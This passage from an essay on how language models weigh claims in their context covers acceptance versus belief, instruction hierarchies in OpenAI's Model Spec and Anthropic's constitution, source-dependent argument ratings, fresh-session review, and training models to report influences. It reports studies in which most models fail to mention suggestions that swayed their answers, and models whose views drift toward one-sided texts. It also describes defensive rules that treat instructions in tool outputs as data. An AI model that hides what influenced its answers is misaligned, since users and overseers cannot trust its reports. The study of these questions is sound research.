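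Of the three, length seems to be the problem that better models have come closest to overcoming. GPT-5 kept 94.0 percent of its initially correct answers in the longest histories of *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of assistants that work with images and text, while the open models lost considerably more. Length also can't easily explain why Grok 4 moved to the right after reading conservative books and to the left after reading progressive ones. If the length had merely confused the model, its answers should have become less consistent without favouring the side it had just read.

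Distinguishing persuasion from imitation is harder, because a one-sided text supplies both arguments and a voice to imitate. Timing offers some evidence, since new arguments should keep adding to a shift, while a model may need only a few turns to infer its role. Temkit found the full effect after five verdicts, and Ding and colleagues found an early change of manner that did not grow steadily. The early shifts in Geng and colleagues' persuasion task look similar, but a persuader may also use its best arguments first. Imitation can also be slow. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, models needed dozens of examples to adopt some personas.

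A better test would give a model the same arguments in different voices, such as Scruton's case for conservatism in his own words, in a neutral summary, and in a hostile review that quotes it fairly. If the arguments caused the change in the model's opinions, all three versions should shift them by about the same amount. If the model was imitating Scruton, the hostile review should shift them least, and its old opinions should return when the user changes the subject.

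## Rules and methods for handling claims in context

A model that sounds conservative while summarizing a conservative book may be doing its job, provided it stops when the user asks what is true. Similarly, a lawyer can argue from a client's account without believing it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, so a rule for handling claims has to cover when to accept them as well as how far to believe them.

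### Accepting a premise without believing it

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversations in terms of their common ground, the information that speakers take for granted as they talk. By his 2002 definition, a claim p is common ground if everyone in the conversation accepts p for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. If A means "everyone accepts that" and B means "everyone believes that", the definition is

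$$A\,p \;\wedge\; B A\,p \;\wedge\; B B A\,p \;\wedge\; \dots$$

The user and the assistant can treat a claim as settled for a conversation without believing it. For example, if a user wants a ghost story set on the day the bridge opened in 1932, the assistant can accept the date and infer that nobody in the crowd owns a television.

Speakers can add a claim to the common ground without asserting it. When someone says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport", listeners will usually take it for granted from then on that the speaker has a sister. David Lewis called this accommodation. A user who asks for a caption for "the bridge's opening in 1932" presupposes the date in the same way. If the assistant writes the caption without comment, a later reader of the transcript, including the assistant itself, could mistake its silence for agreement with the date. The assistant can prevent this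 with a few words, such as "using your date of 1932".

In 1992, Michael Bratman distinguished acceptance from belief. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, and they hold the same beliefs whatever they are doing. But they can accept a claim for practical reasons, and can accept it for one purpose and drop it for another. Someone planning building work might accept that every cost will come in at the top of the estimate, to avoid running out of money, while believing that the total will be lower. An assistant helping with the budget should use the high figures, but if the user asks what the work will probably cost, it should give a lower figure.

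### What users can settle by saying so

When a user writes "call me Sam", the assistant has nothing to check, because the right name is whichever one the user wants. A user's report of a wish, such as wanting a short caption, could be false, but users know what they want better than anyone else does and seldom have a reason to mislead an assistant about it. Neither reason for accepting what the user says applies to the year a bridge opened. If a user decides that a plaque will read "1932", the assistant should help with the plaque, but the decision is not evidence that the bridge opened that year.

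Claims about a user's profession are harder to handle. Users know what their profession is, but some have a reason to lie about it, such as claiming to be a nurse to get information about dangerous doses. An assistant can accept the claim when choosing how technical to be, since a false claim would do little harm there, and still look for more evidence before relying on it for something risky.

### When acceptance should end

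An accepted premise should stop affecting the assistant's answers when the user sincerely asks what is true, or when an answer will guide a decision outside the task for which the assistant accepted the premise. Let x be a sincere question about the real world, c the conversation, and c⁻ the same conversation without the premise. If the premise was pure invention, the assistant's stated belief should satisfy

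$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x, c^-).$$

If the user also believes the premise, the two sides should differ only by the evidential weight of the user's testimony, which was 1.10 in log-odds in the bridge example.

An experimenter could test this by asking two questions after the ghost story. The assistant should answer 1932 when asked "When did the bridge open in the story?" It should answer as if the story had never been told when asked "When did the real bridge open? I'm writing a museum label." Existing results suggest that models would often, but not always, pass. The models that Sturgeon and colleagues cast as historical figures usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, but Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's representations only partly recovered after the AI in the conversation criticized its earlier behaviour.

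Some questions could be about either the story or the real world. A user who asks mid-story how deep the river is under the bridge may want a detail for the next scene or may be planning to swim there. If an invented answer could hurt someone, the assistant should say whether it means the fictional river or the real one. Otherwise it can stay in the story, since stopping to confirm every detail would disrupt the storytelling.

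Summaries can also make acceptance look like belief, if they keep the date and drop the words "in the story".

### Authority to instruct and reasons to believe

Developers' rules for their models deal mostly with who may give instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. In the order adopted in September 2025, "root" rules come first and nobody can override them in a conversation. System, developer and user instructions follow, and then guidelines, which are defaults. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version that treated quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as "untrusted data", a warning about obeying such text rather than about its accuracy.

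A model can also be given more freedom to follow a source's instructions without gaining any reason to believe the source's claims. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Suppose the user asks the assistant to submit the bridge photograph to a museum, and the museum's web page asks for captions of under 20 words. The assistant should keep the caption under 20 words because the user wants the submission to succeed, but this doesn't give it a reason to trust the page's date for the bridge.

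| Text in the context | Authority to instruct | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| User's own message | Yes, within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer | Strong on the user's wishes, variable on public facts |
| Pasted document | None by default | Depends on its author, date and evidence |
| Tool output | None by default, sometimes implicit | Depends on the tool and on what it read |
| Assistant's earlier answer | None | No stronger than the grounds for it |

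OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reports that on October 29, 2026, the company reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Users are the best source on both, so a saved memory that a user likes short captions is good evidence of what they want, though tastes change. But if a saved memory states that a bridge opened in 1932, it records a conclusion without the evidence for it, and guidance about preferences does not determine how much to trust it.

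How closely models follow the Model Spec is also uncertain. The German news site KIberblick's article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In tests of compliance with an earlier version, OpenAI scored GPT-4o at 72 percent, GPT-5 Thinking at 89 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87. Those scores cover everything in the document, including tone, so they don't show how well the models weigh claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach models or readers what to do in hard cases. A careful user contradicting an old but official document would be a hard case.

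Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also starts with authority. The Decoder reports that it names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its interface, and users. Instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs count only as information. The constitution also gives some advice about credibility. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be more sceptical of low-quality websites. Anthropic may cover details such as tool integrations in separate guidelines.

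The constitution's guidance on Claude's own reasoning is about tampering. Channels that only Claude can write to are usually more secure than those that users or operators can write to, but Claude should never assume that any channel is completely secure. This is good advice for judging who wrote a sentence, but it doesn't settle whether the sentence is right, because reasoning that nobody has tampered with can still contain a guess. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrote, without any tampering, that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005".

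Sorting claims by channel is easy, and it has an advantage over judging them by their wording because the application sets the labels. Adding the word "verified" to a web page does not change its label. But one channel carries claims of very different quality. Suppose that half of a user's claims are about the user and are right 98 percent of the time, and the other half are about public facts and are right 70 percent of the time. On questions with two answers, a model that trusted every claim at the channel's average of 84 percent would use a likelihood ratio of 5.25. The correct ratios are 49 for the personal claims and 2.3 for the public ones.

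### Norms for judging arguments by their source

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes that developers write explicit norms for how models form and express beliefs, as they already do for conduct. The paper appeared in January 2026, and an October revision added a preregistered experiment. Five chat models and an automated evaluator rated the strength of six short political arguments attributed to different sources, with a separate request for each rating. GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security and AI at 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. An argument about civil rights scored 0.742 for CODEPINK and 0.721 for College Republicans. A model that preferred one of the groups would have shown the same gap on both arguments. Loi thinks a likely reason is that the model marked an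 argument down when it did not expect that group to make it.

In an earlier exploratory test, Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 could defend opposite policies. It ended one conversation by saying that an argument should stand on its reasoning regardless of who makes it, and another by stressing the importance of considering the source. Loi thinks each policy is right in some situations. A reader who can check a claim directly, as with a proof, should ignore who made it. Loi calls this verification, and in this situation evidence screens off the speaker's authority. When the reader can't check a claim, it is testimony, and the speaker's expertise and interests are evidence.

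Many claims need both treatments. Suppose the engineer's report argues that the bridge cannot have opened in 1932 because its main girders arrived in 1933. The assistant can check that a bridge without girders cannot open, but it has to take the engineer's word for the delivery date. Loi recommends dividing such claims into parts and telling the user how the assistant treated each one. The proposal has eight principles. The provenance principle requires a model to distinguish what it got from training, inference, the context and outside searches. The revisability principle requires it to change its policies for good reasons but not under social pressure alone.

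Loi also wants models to give extra credit to statements that cost the speaker something. Suppose a town has booked a centenary celebration for 2032, so its officials would rather the bridge had opened in 1932. If the true year is 1934, they admit it half the time, and if it is 1932, they say "1934" only 2 percent of the time. A statement from them that the year was 1934 then has a likelihood ratio of 25, while "1932" has a ratio of only about 2 in favour of 1932. But the credit depends on the officials having really said it. If a tenth of such quotations are inventions by people who want the answer to be 1934, the ratio becomes

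$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1} \approx 4.7.$$

A small chance that an admission was forged removes most of its value. Loi accepts that an admission loses its credit when the attribution is doubtful. Attribution in a transcript is nearly always doubtful, since anyone can type a name above an argument.

The opposing view, which Loi calls Platonic, is that a model should judge arguments by fixed standards and ignore who makes them. Its best defence is that outsiders can test whether a model complies by changing the name on an argument and seeing whether the rating changes. Loi's norms allow a claim's rating to depend on its source, and two systems that follow them may reach different conclusions. Loi concedes that a difference in ratings between sources only identifies a case to examine, and that turning the principles into auditable standards is future work. Until then,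 a model could excuse almost any rating by pointing to the speaker's supposed interests.

Part of the test is still usable if models do as Loi asks and judge the quality of an argument's reasoning separately from the speaker's credibility and from whether the speaker really made the argument. An auditor can then require the reasoning score to stay the same whichever speaker is named, while allowing confidence in the conclusion to change where a premise rests on the speaker's word. GPT-6 Sol rated the argument's strength, so a gap of 0.28 between its ratings of one text should be explained even under Loi's norms.

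Loi's two constitutions are also less opposed than they look, because a fixed standard can take sources into account. Bayes' rule is a fixed standard, and under it the town's admission counted for more than its denial, without any special principle about statements that go against the speaker's interests. Loi allows that a more sophisticated Platonic approach could include rules about sources, but doubts that anyone could list in advance how much every statement would hurt every speaker. Applying Bayes' rule requires an estimate for the case at hand rather than a full list, and Loi's advice to look into a speaker's interests helps with that estimate.

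### Reviewing work in a fresh session

A developer can change how much of its history a model sees, instead of telling the model how to weigh that history. Adding a word such as "Wait" leaves the whole history in place, and a sliding window drops the older turns. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), the model sees only the finished work, which it reviews in a new session with no record of the request, the earlier discussion or who wrote the work.

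Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them three times under each of four conditions. In the table, precision is the percentage of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the percentage of planted errors that the review found, and F1 combines the two.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
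|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session | Full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Separate session with the request | Original request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | Full history and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correcting for multiple comparisons). It did not clearly beat a single same-session review (p = 0.26), although the first version of the paper, from March 2026, had reported that it did. Song later found that, in one of the three same-session runs, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's own output. Without that run, most of the advantage disappeared. The fresh session also ranked first in only one of the three runs.

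The second review's poor result would be expected if the model built on its first review instead of looking again, but Song notes that the language of the reviews also differed between these conditions. Reviewers found less than a third of the planted errors in every condition. The reviewer that saw the original request did no better than the one that saw only the work, which is surprising if context helps in judging whether work meets its purpose.

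A fresh session catches planted errors more easily than real ones. A model that learned a false date in training will probably repeat it in a new session, because its training has not changed. Tsui found that models rarely caught their own real mistakes, even when these appeared in a user's message. A fresh session can keep the model from counting its earlier answer as extra evidence, but the model still has the same misconceptions, so its approval is weaker evidence than approval from someone with separate knowledge. It also cannot check the work against anything the user said only in the discarded conversation.

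### Training models to report what influenced them

A model could keep its history and tell the user which parts of it changed the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this would help. When a model agrees with an answer the user suggested, its agreement adds evidence only if it would have given that answer without the suggestion, and the transcript doesn't show whether it would have.

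To test whether a suggestion influenced the model's answer, the researchers remove the suggestion and ask the question four more times. They count the suggestion as influential if the model originally gave the suggested answer but gives it at most once without the suggestion, and as not influential if the model still gives that answer at least three times. They exclude cases with exactly two. The model has to end its reply with a line that names what it relied on, or "none".

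Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading models on questions that included a suggestion from the user. Nine of them mentioned influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini mentioned influential suggestions in 71 percent of cases, but it also mentioned suggestions that made no difference in 65 percent of cases. The researchers accounted for both kinds of error by averaging each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure, and no model scored above 66 percent.

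Their training method, CREDIT, changes only the final line of each of a model's own replies so that it matches the result of the removal test, then fine-tunes the model on the corrected replies. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives results for user suggestions, in percent.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Influential suggestions omitted before | After |
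|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49 | 86 | 100 | 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 90 | 19 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60 | 87 | 66 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62 | 85 | 56 | 19 |

Easy cases inflate these scores, because a model whose answer disagrees with a suggestion clearly didn't adopt it. When Qwen3-8B's answer agreed with the suggestion, training raised its score from 49 to 77 percent. If half of such answers depended on the suggestion and the model erred equally often in both directions, a user who read "none" could be 77 percent sure that the answer didn't depend on the suggestion.

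Where the model learned to mention an influence mattered a good deal. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, it scored 74 percent in its reasoning but 50 percent in the final reply, which is all the user reads. The range of influences used in training also mattered, as it did when Park and colleagues fine-tuned models on withdrawn claims. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on tool outputs from 72 to 53 percent, because it learned to credit the user or nobody. Training on all four types of influence raised that score to 84 percent and helped with some types the model had not seen, but barely improved its reports about notes in the system prompt. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and another AI's answer was the influential one, the two Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 percent of cases.

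A reliable report of this kind would be useful in the bridge conversation. If the assistant had first answered "1932 (relying on your date)", a later reader would know not to count that answer as a second source for the date. The note could also survive in a summary after the software removed the reasoning. But CREDIT reveals an influence and does not reduce it. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether models can report the influence of their own earlier turns.

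The removal test would need changing for that purpose. Suppose the user and the assistant have both said "1932", and either statement alone would make the assistant repeat it. Removing only one wouldn't change the answer, so the test would show no influence from either. An experimenter would have to remove both, along with any text derived from them. The test also doesn't measure changes in confidence. If a remark raises a model's confidence in the same answer from 60 to 95 percent, the remark may count as having made no difference.

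### What a model loses by distrusting its history

All these methods address models that trust their context too much, and developers could overcorrect. Suppose a user has given an assistant ten independent facts about a project, each of which deserves 95 percent confidence. The probability that all ten are right is about 60 percent, so a plan that needs every one of them has a fair chance of working. A wary assistant that halved the log-odds of each fact would put each at 81 percent and the whole set at about 13 percent, which would give it a reason to question the user again about nearly everything.

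Some statements in a conversation's history record decisions, and an assistant would be wrong to doubt them as if they were factual claims. If the user and the assistant have agreed to call a file "bridge-final" or to write dates in the British style, that agreement is part of their common ground and doesn't depend on evidence.

Distrust also makes an assistant repeat work. If an earlier result is right with probability p, a new check catches an error with probability r, and the check costs k, then checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than

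$$\frac{k}{r\,(1-p)}.$$

If a result is 95 percent reliable and a check catches every error, checking is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake would be more than 20 times the burden of the check. Song reports that fresh sessions found 40 percent of the most serious planted errors, and at that rate the harm would have to be more than 50 times the burden. The formula also leaves out the new errors that checking can introduce, as it did when Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running totals.

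An assistant that ignores its earlier answers will also contradict them. When Kumaran and colleagues hid GPT-4o's first answer and gave it no new information, it changed its answer about a third of the time. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but a user who has already printed "1934" on a museum label cannot tell whether a new answer of "1932" is a correction or random variation. An assistant that changes its answer should be able to name the evidence or the mistake that led to the change, because otherwise it has no better reason to believe the new answer than the old one.
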